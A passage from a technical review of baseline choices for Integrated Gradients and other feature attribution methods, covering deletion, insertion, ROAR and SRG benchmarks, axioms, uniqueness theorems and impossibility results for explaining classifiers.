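| Black | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 2 |
| White | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |

With black filler, the outputs add up to 1 for the black baseline and 5 for the white one, so the black baseline scores better. With white filler, the totals are 12 and 2, so the white baseline scores better.

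This happens in every linear model. If the filler for feature i is rᵢ, replacing that feature lowers the output by

sᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

which is the feature's IG score with r as the baseline. The first feature to go lowers all n outputs in the sum, the second lowers n − 1 of them, and the last lowers only one. Writing s₍ⱼ₎ for the drop caused by the j-th deletion, the total is

n × f(x) − Σⱼ (n − j + 1) × s₍ⱼ₎

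The total is lowest when the largest drops come first, so IG produces the best possible ranking when its baseline matches the filler. The same is true for additive models, in which replacing a feature lowers the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ). In a deep network the features interact, so a matching baseline does not necessarily give the best ranking, but it may still have an advantage.

As with a constant baseline, the test also misses any contribution from pixels that already match the filler colour, because replacing them changes nothing. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the most common filler for photographs is the dataset's average colour, which is usually grey, yet individual grey pixels can still contribute to a model's decision.

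### Early comparisons on photographs

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on Inception V4, using 1,000 correctly classified photographs and 500 samples per method. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and tracked the logit of the true class as a fraction of its original value. They tested two replacements for the removed pixels, the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph, and included a random ranking as a control.

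Expected gradients (EG) with training images or uniform noise as baselines beat most of the other methods. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed this match and asked whether uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and training images if it replaced them with pixels from another photograph. They left both experiments to future work.

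The average-colour filler may also favour the two winning methods. In a linear model, they are equivalent to using the average training image and mid-grey as baselines, and both are close to the average colour. But this can't fully explain their results, because they also did well with the blurred filler.

Another weakness of removing single pixels is that neighbouring pixels still show roughly what was there. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore also removed a box of pixels around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map's centre of mass is near the middle of the picture, which is usually where the object is, so the test can barely distinguish a good map from a meaningless one.

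### Tables instead of pictures

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on five sets of tabular data.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity, from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 | 6 |
| Credit card fraud (a sample) | 50,000 | 30 | 2 |
| Crime in US communities | 1,993 | 100 | 2 |
| Spam emails | 4,601 | 57 | 2 |
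| COMPAS, reoffending by defendants | 7,214 | 11 | 2 |

Haug and colleagues tested six baselines with four attribution methods. They applied IG, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to a network with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP to a support vector machine. They then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Blurring a table makes little sense because the order of its columns is arbitrary, so they averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders.

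No baseline was best in every test. The constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-data baselines were competitive on average. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often beat a random baseline only narrowly or not at all. On the fraud data, where 99.8% of the rows belong to one class, all the baselines did equally well.

Uniform noise did poorly on tabular data, although it had done well on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that it is too simple to resemble tabular data. A more specific reason may be that it averages to the midpoint of each feature's range. For pixels, the midpoint is an ordinary grey. But if most card payments are below €100 and the largest is €10,000, the baseline averages about €5,000, far more than a typical payment.

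Haug and colleagues conclude that baselines may work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. The training-data baseline fits this idea. They also count the Gaussian baseline as evidence, because many natural quantities follow a normal distribution. But their Gaussian noise is centred on the row being explained, so it produces values near that row and doesn't represent the data as a whole.

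Preprocessing may explain some of the constant baseline's success. Haug and colleagues shifted every continuous feature so that its average was 0. A baseline of zeros then represents an average row, which is a much better reference than a row with a blood sugar of 0.

### A test with a neutral filler

Tan tried to settle the choice of filler by using the maximum-entropy baseline, the input on which the network is most undecided. The test replaces pixels that have positive scores with pixels from this baseline and measures how much the entropy of the prediction rises. A larger rise is better. Tan ran the test on two networks trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet18 trained on small colour photographs. The table gives average results for most of the baselines.

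| Baseline for IG | Digits, fully connected | Digits, convolutional | Photographs, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map (control) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Average of training data | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
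| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, constant | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, unrestricted | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

A maximum-entropy baseline came first on both digit networks, as would be expected from the circularity of a test that also uses that baseline as its filler. On ResNet18, Gaussian noise came first despite that advantage. The random map scored 0.322 on that network, or 84% of the score for zeros, so most of the rise in entropy came simply from altering the photographs.

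### Eleven fillers

While these studies mainly varied the baseline of the attribution method, Picard and colleagues varied the filler. They tested more than 15 attribution methods, all with default settings, on a ResNet50 and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their 11 fillers were:

- zeros, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
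- uniform or normal noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- the image with the magnitudes or the phases of its waves scrambled

On the ResNet50, the ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test changed greatly with the filler. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing the right filler. Insertion gave more stable rankings across 14,000 explanations. On the transformer, where Picard and colleagues used nine fillers and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion became somewhat unstable.

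They then asked whether the stability of insertion was a good sign. For each image on the way from filler to photograph, they compared the network's internal features with those of the nearest training image. A large distance means the image is out of distribution for that network. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

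The shape of the curves helps explain the difference. The area under a curve comes mostly from the stretches where the output is high. In a deletion test, the output is high mainly at the beginning, while the photograph is almost intact. In an insertion test, a good map raises the output early, and the output stays high while much of the picture is still filler.

Picard and colleagues argue that insertion rewards maps that quickly turn the filler into something the network can recognise, whatever the filler is. A stable ranking may therefore show only that the same maps do this well with each filler.

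### Two results for linear models

Picard and colleagues also studied deletion in linear models, where they could work out the best ranking exactly. In their first proposition, deleted features are set to zero. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so the best order puts the largest values of wᵢxᵢ first. Gradient times input, IG with a zero baseline, and occlusion with zeros all give exactly these scores. RISE, which averages the model's output over many randomly masked copies of the input, gives half of each value plus the same constant for every feature, so it ranks the features in the same order.

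The second proposition concerns a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. The noise averages 1/2, so it changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever xᵢ is, and the best order for removing features depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights, are optimal.

This conclusion has the order backwards. Replacing a feature with zero subtracts wᵢxᵢ from the output, but the noise adds wᵢ/2 on average, so keeping the curve low requires starting with the smallest weights. For example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ has an output of 3 at the input (1, 1). Adding noise to x₁ first gives average outputs of 4 and then 4.5, while starting with x₂ gives 3.5 and then 4.5. The second order is better, but plain gradients rank x₁ first. Plain gradients would be optimal if the noise ranged from −1 to 0. If it ranged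 from −1/2 to 1/2, every order would do equally well on average.

The broader point still holds after the correction, because the best ranking depends on wᵢxᵢ in one test and on the weights alone in the other. Both results also follow from the formula wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). With added noise, the filler is on average the input plus 1/2, so the best ranking is the one IG gives when its baseline is the input shifted by a constant.

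In the experiments, however, the uniform filler replaces the pixel instead of adding to it. The filler's average value is then 1/2, so in a linear model IG with a mid-grey baseline would give the best ranking. The second proposition therefore does not explain the results with that filler, even for a linear model.

Picard and colleagues show that in a linear model, the same ranking is best for both insertion and deletion. In theory, insertion should depend on the filler as much as deletion does, so its greater stability on ResNet50 must come from how deep networks respond to the images in the test.

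### Removing information or staying realistic

A good filler should remove the information in the pixels it replaces without pushing the image out of distribution for the network. Picard and colleagues tested 11 fillers, and none did both well. They measured the remaining information by the size of the network's logits, and the fillers that removed the most information also pushed images out of distribution fastest. Several fillers still contained evidence for particular classes, since the network classified with high confidence images made entirely of filler.

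Their own zero-activation image gave a better compromise. They observed the trade-off in the fillers they tried, and no theorem establishes it for every filler.

Generative models can fill a gap with realistic content, but a good enough model can make the test uninformative by restoring what was deleted. In one of Picard and colleagues' examples, one map selected scattered pixels at random and another selected a coherent region. The generative model repaired both pictures so well that the two maps would get similar deletion scores.

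Simple fillers cause a different problem when the deleted pixels are scattered. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how deleting isolated pixels can lower the network's output because it wasn't trained on such images, even if the missing pixels carried little information. A speckled attribution map can therefore do well on a deletion test just because the deletions make the image unfamiliar to the network.

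### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on them. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be less accurate.

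An experiment with random removal shows why this matters. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was evidently still there, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on images like these.

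Hooker and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

On photographs, IG with a black baseline and 25 steps found the important pixels no better than a random ranking did. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did no better. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine maps from several noisy copies of the image, did far better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result for IG on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where the retrained network's accuracy did not drop until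 70% of the pixels were removed.

This result is only weak evidence against IG, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a dataset with two strongly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate explanation gives all the credit to that feature. But if the test removes it, the new network learns to use the second and stays accurate, so the explanation appears to have failed.

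Neighbouring pixels are correlated in much the same way. If a speckled map removes every other pixel, a retrained network can infer the missing ones from the rest, whereas a smooth map removes whole regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR. The CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this, since smoothing one method's maps raised its performance to the level of the best methods. A baseline may therefore score better in ROAR because its maps are smoother, even if they are no more accurate.

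Retraining does help with the choice of filler. A grey pixel keeps its value when the software replaces it with the same grey, but the retrained network can't distinguish an original grey pixel from filler. Retraining takes a lot of compute, though. Hooker and colleagues needed 1,350 training runs to test 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five networks for each combination. They did not vary IG's baseline, which would have multiplied the number of runs.

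### Combining two orders of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, try to make the test independent of the filler without retraining. They delete the patches of an image twice, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. If the map is good, the output should fall quickly in the first run and stay high for as long as possible in the second. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first.

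The filler affects how much each run can improve on random deletion. Suppose that deleting patches in random order gives an area of 0.9 because the filler barely disrupts the network. Deleting the least important patches first can then raise the area by at most 0.1, so that run hardly separates good maps from bad ones. Deleting the most important patches first can lower it by up to 0.9. If the random area is 0.1, the two limits are swapped. They always add up to 1, so the highest possible SRG is the same for every filler.

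Blücher and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, using all 40 combinations of five fillers, four patch sizes and two networks. Deleting the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and deleting the least important first produced 23. SRG produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

The two networks had the same architecture but were trained differently. One had learned to ignore plain patches and still recognised objects when much of the image was deleted, so how well a filler removes information also depends on the network's training.

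Matching fillers still had an advantage under SRG. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several fillers and found that the best results nearly always came from using the same filler in the explanation and the test. In a test that filled patches from their surroundings, Shapley values computed with that filler scored 0.47, while those computed with the average colour scored 0.40. Even the mismatched version beat every other method, which suggests that matching the filler matters less than the choice of method. IG scored 0.23, slightly below plain gradients at 0.25, but the researchers ran IG only with a zero baseline.

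Picard and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 attribution methods and 10 fillers and found that SRG was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues got consistent rankings because none of their fillers removed much information.

The three-pixel model shows that SRG can depend on the filler. With black filler, the map from the black baseline gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0 in one order and 3, 2 and 0 in the other. With sums in place of areas, its SRG is 5 − 1 = 4, while the map from the white baseline gets −4. With white filler, the black baseline's map gets 2 − 12 = −10 and the white baseline's map gets 10. SRG puts different fillers on a common scale, but it still gives a higher score to the baseline that matches the filler.

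Some later work nevertheless relies on SRG with a single filler. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses it with the average colour of each image, on the grounds that SRG is more reliable than either order alone. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that innocent-looking changes to a test's settings can greatly alter its results, and more cautiously proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

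### Judging maps by eye

People often judge a baseline by whether the resulting heatmap highlights the object. Sturmfels and colleagues show how this can mislead, using decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the digit. For the digit y, the corner is set to 255 × y/9, so it is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate.

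Sturmfels and colleagues compared two maps. An edge detector with some smoothing, which ignores the network, traced the outline of the digit. EG, with training images as baselines, highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, although most people would prefer the edge detector's map.

The decoy also shows where particular baselines fail. IG with a black baseline gives the corner of a 0 no credit, even though its blackness reveals the digit. EG with training images is weakest for mid-gray corners, such as that of a 4, because the corner's value for a 4 is about 113, close to the average of 127.5 if all digits are equally common.

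Another common check compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same network with random weights. It assumes that a good method should give different maps for the two. Sturmfels and colleagues built a counterexample by scattering noise across the digits, with the intensity of the noise revealing the correct label. EG then gave similar-looking maps for an accurate network and a random one. Sturmfels and colleagues chose the data to produce this result, and they still consider the check informative on ordinary images.

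### Data with known answers

Synthetic data can avoid the need for a filler. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generate artificial pictures of birds and can leave out a given part instead of covering it with grey, so its absence has a clear meaning. They then compare the network's output with and without the part. This tests explanations of parts, but it does not determine the right score for each pixel.

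Researchers can build the network as well as the data. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanations of molecules on 14 networks with known inner workings. It uses IG with a baseline of zeros, and justifies this choice by noting that all 14 networks predict "no pattern" for that input. The baseline therefore meets the neutrality condition, but this does not show that IG's scores are right.

Testing on a system with known equations does not settle the choice of baseline either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies attribution methods to Lorenz-63, a system of three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, IG gives all three variables little importance near the centre. But IG multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is small there, so low scores need not mean that the variables matter less. The paper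 also warns that an average state may never occur in the real system, which could be a problem for a model trained only on real states.

### Varying the baseline of IG in 2026

Some recent work changes only the baseline of the attribution method. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) runs IG on recordings of brain activity from both a zero baseline and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, to check whether the importance of each electrode depends on the baseline. If the recordings fluctuate around zero, however, the noise also averages to about zero, which makes the two baselines more similar than they look. Agreement between them would then be little evidence about other baselines.

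Besides black and blurred baselines, Kim and colleagues tested the average colour and two methods that take other paths from the baseline to the input. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

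Each method did best with a different baseline, so a ranking of baselines obtained with one path may not hold for another.

Kim and colleagues emphasise that Spectral IG is the least sensitive to the baseline, with a gap of 0.03 between its best and worst results, compared with 0.15 for IG. This makes the choice of baseline less risky for a user who cares about this test. The three baselines may still give different maps, because very different rankings of the pixels can produce nearly the same score.

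## What has been proved about baselines

Researchers have proved that Integrated Gradients (IG) satisfies a list of desirable properties, or axioms, and that under further conditions it is the only method that does. These proofs don't show which baseline is right, because IG satisfies the axioms with every baseline. A deletion test can't settle the question either, because the values it substitutes for deleted features are already a choice of baseline.

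### Axioms that hold for every baseline

Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by these axioms:

- Sensitivity: if x and x' differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature that the model ignores scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
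- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x', they get equal scores.

Integrated Gradients satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and linearity for any baseline x'. If x and x' differ in one feature, only that feature has a non-zero difference term, so by completeness it gets all of f(x) − f(x'). If the model ignores a feature, the gradient with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, including on the path from x', so the feature gets zero attribution. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, and linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients.

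Symmetry does mention the values in x', but it restricts the scores only when the two features have the same baseline value. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). A path that raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ gives scores of 0 and 1, which violates symmetry. IG on the straight line from the baseline (1, 0) gives the same scores without violating symmetry, because the two features differ in that baseline.

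Some lists of axioms even require baseline blindness. The axioms behind SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, include missingness. In Sarpong and Commey's version, a feature must score zero if its value xᵢ equals its baseline value x'ᵢ.

### What the uniqueness theorems establish

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved the oldest uniqueness theorem, which is about games. A value function v gives the payoff of every coalition of players and is zero for the empty coalition. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the full payoff among the players satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

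The proof uses the fact that every value function v is a weighted sum of simple games. In each game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside T get nothing. By symmetry and completeness, the members of T split the 1 equally. Linearity then determines each player's share in v.

Applying Shapley's theorem to a model requires turning the model into a game. Baseline Shapley does this by giving every absent feature its value from the baseline x'. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) produces a game that has value 1 only when both features are present, so each feature gets 1/2. The baseline (1, 0) produces a game that has value 1 whenever x₂ is present, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. The theorem gives a unique attribution for each game, but it doesn't determine which game to use.

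*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness for a given model f, input x and simplification function hₓ, which converts a list of present and absent features into an input to the model. hₓ determines what an absent feature looks like, so that choice comes before the proof.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of defining v give such different results that they make "the uniqueness result meaningless". One alternative to a baseline defines v(S) as the model's average output over the training examples that match the input being explained on the features in S. In their example, the model has two features, x and y, but its output is f = y². Nearly all the data consist of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, and one very rare point is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output at (5, 5) is 25. Either coordinate of the rare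 point identifies it, so each feature gets half of the difference, or about 11.25. The feature x is therefore not a dummy player in this game, even though the model never uses it.

In their linear model of diabetes, which used only three of ten features, this method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise, so that no two patients shared a value, would make all ten scores identical. Baseline Shapley gives the seven unused features scores of zero with any baseline.

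Sundararajan and Najmi also present a uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley. According to *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), Baseline Shapley and IG share several axioms, but only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity. This axiom requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, then raising that feature in the input never lowers its score. IG can violate it, for example when the model outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0).

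| Input | Output | IG scores | Baseline Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output but lowers the feature's IG score from 1 to 0. This can't happen with Baseline Shapley, whatever the baseline, because each marginal contribution is the output with xᵢ minus the output with x'ᵢ, and only the first term changes when xᵢ rises. Demand monotonicity is therefore a reason to prefer Baseline Shapley to IG, but not to prefer any particular baseline.

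The uniqueness results for IG concern the path, and the baseline is one of their inputs. The claim is that when both ends are fixed, symmetry and the other axioms single out the straight line, though Lundstrom and colleagues found fault with the original argument. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave three more sets of axioms for IG in 2025, and that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

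FRInGe, which ends its path at an even prediction instead of a chosen image, also relies on a uniqueness theorem. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that its measure of distance between predictions is, up to scale, the only one that satisfies a basic statistical invariance, and that the shortest path between two predictions is unique. Neither fact proves that the path should end at the even prediction. They say that another reference, such as a prediction that favours one alternative class, may suit a different problem.

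### Any scores can come from some baseline

A short calculation shows how little the axioms restrict the scores. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the IG score of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ). Suppose someone wants the scores to be a₁, ..., aₙ. If no weight is zero, solving for the baseline gives

x'ᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ / wᵢ

In a linear model, any list of feature scores is therefore the IG explanation of the prediction from some baseline, and it satisfies all of IG's axioms with that baseline. The same is true of Baseline Shapley, which gives the same scores as IG in a linear model.

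If the features have a limited range, so do the scores. For a pixel between 0 and 1 with a positive weight, the score can be anything from wᵢ(xᵢ − 1) to wᵢxᵢ. With a weight of 1 and a value of 0.8, the range is −0.2 to 0.8. Unless the pixel is pure black or pure white, a user can still make its score positive or negative by changing the baseline. As with x₁x₂, requiring the model's output on the baseline to be zero fixes only the sum of the scores.

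Calling a baseline unbiased therefore requires saying what the scores should be without referring to the baseline. The table shows some candidates for these scores, using the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 4), where the output is 10. The average of the data is (5, 1).

| What the scores should measure | Scores | Baseline that gives them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 2 and 1 | (2, 3) |
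| Each feature's term in the formula | 6 and 4 | (0, 0) |
| The effect of differing from the average | −4 and 3 | (5, 1) |
| Equal shares of the output | 5 and 5 | (0.5, −1) |

Each baseline gives exactly the right scores for its own row and the wrong scores for the other three. The first three rows are things a reasonable person might want to know. The fourth is arbitrary, but it satisfies the axioms equally well.

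The results closest to a proof that a baseline is unbiased also lack an independent standard for correct scores. Deng and colleagues define an unbiased baseline by its distance from the input in each feature, without saying what the correct scores are. Geiger and colleagues treat the scores from their perfect counterfactual as correct, so they bound the difference between one baseline's scores and another's.

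### A limit on averaging

Since every constant baseline hides some value, an obvious hope is that a well-chosen distribution of baselines would hide none. For additive models, this is impossible under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose each gᵢ is continuous on an interval of valid values, every baseline lies within the valid range, and the user fixes the distribution D before seeing the input. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so

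min gᵢ ≤ E[gᵢ(x'ᵢ)] ≤ max gᵢ

In an additive model, expected gradients (EG) gives feature i the score gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(x'ᵢ)]. If gᵢ is continuous on an interval, it takes every value between its minimum and its maximum, including the average E[gᵢ(x'ᵢ)]. Some valid value of xᵢ therefore scores exactly zero, whatever the other features are.

In the blood-sugar model, the risk term falls linearly from 1 at a reading of 0 to 0 at a reading of 70. If the baseline readings are spread evenly between 0 and 140, the average risk term is 0.25. A patient with a reading of 52.5 also has a risk term of 0.25, so blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though the model assigns this patient more risk than it would at any reading above 70. Changing the baseline distribution D changes which reading gets a zero attribution, but there is always at least one.

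Other methods share EG's limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties that IG, EG and SHAP all have. A complete method gives scores that add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baselines. A linear method, in the paper's sense, scores each feature of an additive model as if that feature's function were the whole model. Together, these properties give the formula above, because completeness allows only one possible score when a model has one feature. Any complete and linear method therefore has the same blind values in an additive model.

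A weaker result holds for models with interactions. When inputs and baselines come from the same distribution, each feature's EG scores average to zero. If the model's gradients are also continuous and the valid inputs form a box, the score varies continuously over the box, so it must equal zero at some valid input. That input may not resemble anything in the data, though, and the feature value that scores zero can now depend on the other features.

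A baseline can avoid giving any value a score of zero when the assumptions don't hold. If a feature has only two values, there may be no value between them to score zero. In the earlier linear model of handwritten digits, a certain pixel scores 0.3 when it is blank and −0.7 when it has ink. A baseline outside the valid range can also avoid the zero. With a weight of 1 and a baseline of −1, a pixel between 0 and 1 always scores between 1 and 2. But no valid image has a pixel of −1, and every pixel with a positive weight gets a positive score under this baseline.

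A defender of averaging can reply that a zero means "same as the reference", as it does for a patient of average age in a linear model. This is a good reply as long as people read the scores as comparisons. It is a little strained for the reading of 52.5, which scores zero because comparisons with healthier and sicker patients cancel, not because it resembles a typical reading. The reply also doesn't support taking the zero to mean that the model ignores blood sugar.

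### Baselines that depend on the input

The proof for additive models fails if the baseline depends on the input, because E[gᵢ(x'ᵢ)] is then not a fixed number. The maximum-distance baseline, for example, depends on the input and avoids blindness.

But a similar argument shows that a baseline that varies continuously with the input can still give a feature a score of zero in any model. As xᵢ moves from its lowest valid value to its highest, with all other features fixed, a valid x'ᵢ must start at or above xᵢ and end at or below it. If x'ᵢ changes continuously along the way, the two must be equal somewhere. At that point the difference term xᵢ − x'ᵢ is zero, so feature i scores zero. For a blurred baseline, this happens when a pixel equals the weighted average of its neighbours.

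A single baseline that stays within the valid range can therefore avoid the zero score only by jumping as the input changes. The maximum-distance baseline jumps in the middle of the range, where a pixel of 127 gets a baseline of 255 and a pixel of 128 gets a baseline of 0. With a weight of 1, their scores are −128 and 128, although the two greys look the same. Setting the baseline by adding a constant to every feature avoids the jump, but puts the baseline outside the valid range for some inputs.

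### Input invariance

A more modest requirement is that the scores shouldn't change when someone merely re-encodes the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, call this input invariance. As in Tan's later test, they add a fixed vector m to every input and adjust the network to cancel it. If a neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, its new bias is

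b₂ = b − wᵀm

The neuron's value for the shifted input is wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm, which equals the original value, wᵀx + b. Later layers therefore receive the same numbers, and the two networks have identical outputs and gradients on corresponding inputs.

The first experiment in "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" used handwritten digits and a three-layer network. One version of the network took pixels between 0 and 1, and the other took the same pixels shifted by −1, so they ran from −1 to 0. Plain gradients produced identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros did not. Zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so IG with this baseline assigns zero attribution to the background in the first version and to the digit's white strokes in the second.

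IG passed when Kindermans and colleagues set every pixel of the reference to the lowest value in the dataset, which is black in both encodings. The reason is that IG gives the same scores whenever the reference moves with the data:

(x + m) − (x' + m) = x − x'

The gradients along the two paths also match, so nothing in the formula changes.

The black reference failed when m was a checkerboard instead of a uniform shift. The images gained a checkerboard while the reference stayed uniform, and the pattern appeared in the maps. In another experiment, Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift that would make gradient times input display a hand-drawn cat, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the IG maps with both references.

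They tested only the first two references in the table below. The other results follow from checking whether x − x' stays the same.

| Reference for IG | Uniform shift | Shift that varies by pixel |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Scores change | Scores change |
| Lowest value in the dataset, in every pixel | No change | Scores change |
| Blurred copy of the input | No change | Scores usually change |
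| Training examples, or their average | No change | No change |
| Input plus Gaussian noise | No change | No change |
| A chosen image, shifted by m like the data | No change | No change |

As the last row shows, any image passes the test if the user converts it along with the data. Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom of affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same under this kind of conversion, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and IG satisfies it with every baseline. The input invariance test can detect a baseline defined by a number, such as zero, when the user meant a color, such as black, but it can't show that black is the right baseline.

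Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data before computing attributions, but acknowledge that this helps only against the shifts it cancels. They call for research into references that are reliable under all transformations.

### From scores to the model's behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a user can learn from an attribution score. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether raising their credit score slightly would increase their chance of approval. Someone computes the attribution of the credit score and uses it to decide between two hypotheses, that the model's output rises or that it falls as the credit score increases near the applicant's value.

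They judge such a decision rule by its worst cases. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, of correctly keeping that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, of correctly rejecting the first. Their main theorem is that for any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of the cases where the output falls, it can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 10% of the cases where the output rises. Guessing at random, without using the attribution, already reaches this limit.

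The theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the baseline's value for the feature must sometimes fall outside the window that the user cares about. A black baseline does this for any pixel that isn't nearly black. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the window with a piecewise linear function outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can do this when the behaviour inside the window is piecewise linear.

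A model with one feature shows how the proof works. The input is 1, the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1, and the baseline is 0. Every model in the table outputs 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 − f(0).

| Behaviour inside the window | Output at the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 1 |
| Falls | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 |
| Rises | 1 | 0 |
| Rises | 3 | −2 |

The score depends on what the model does at 0, but the user is asking what it does near 1. A score of 1 doesn't show whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near 1, and a score of zero is no safer to interpret. One study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the overall result, which doesn't follow in general.

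The scores in the table are all correct. A score of 1 is the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0. The theorem is about what people infer from the scores, and it holds for every baseline that meets the first assumption, so switching to another such baseline doesn't help. Bilodeau and colleagues name two causes, the baseline and completeness. Completeness makes the scores add up to a total that has little to do with how the model responds to small changes.

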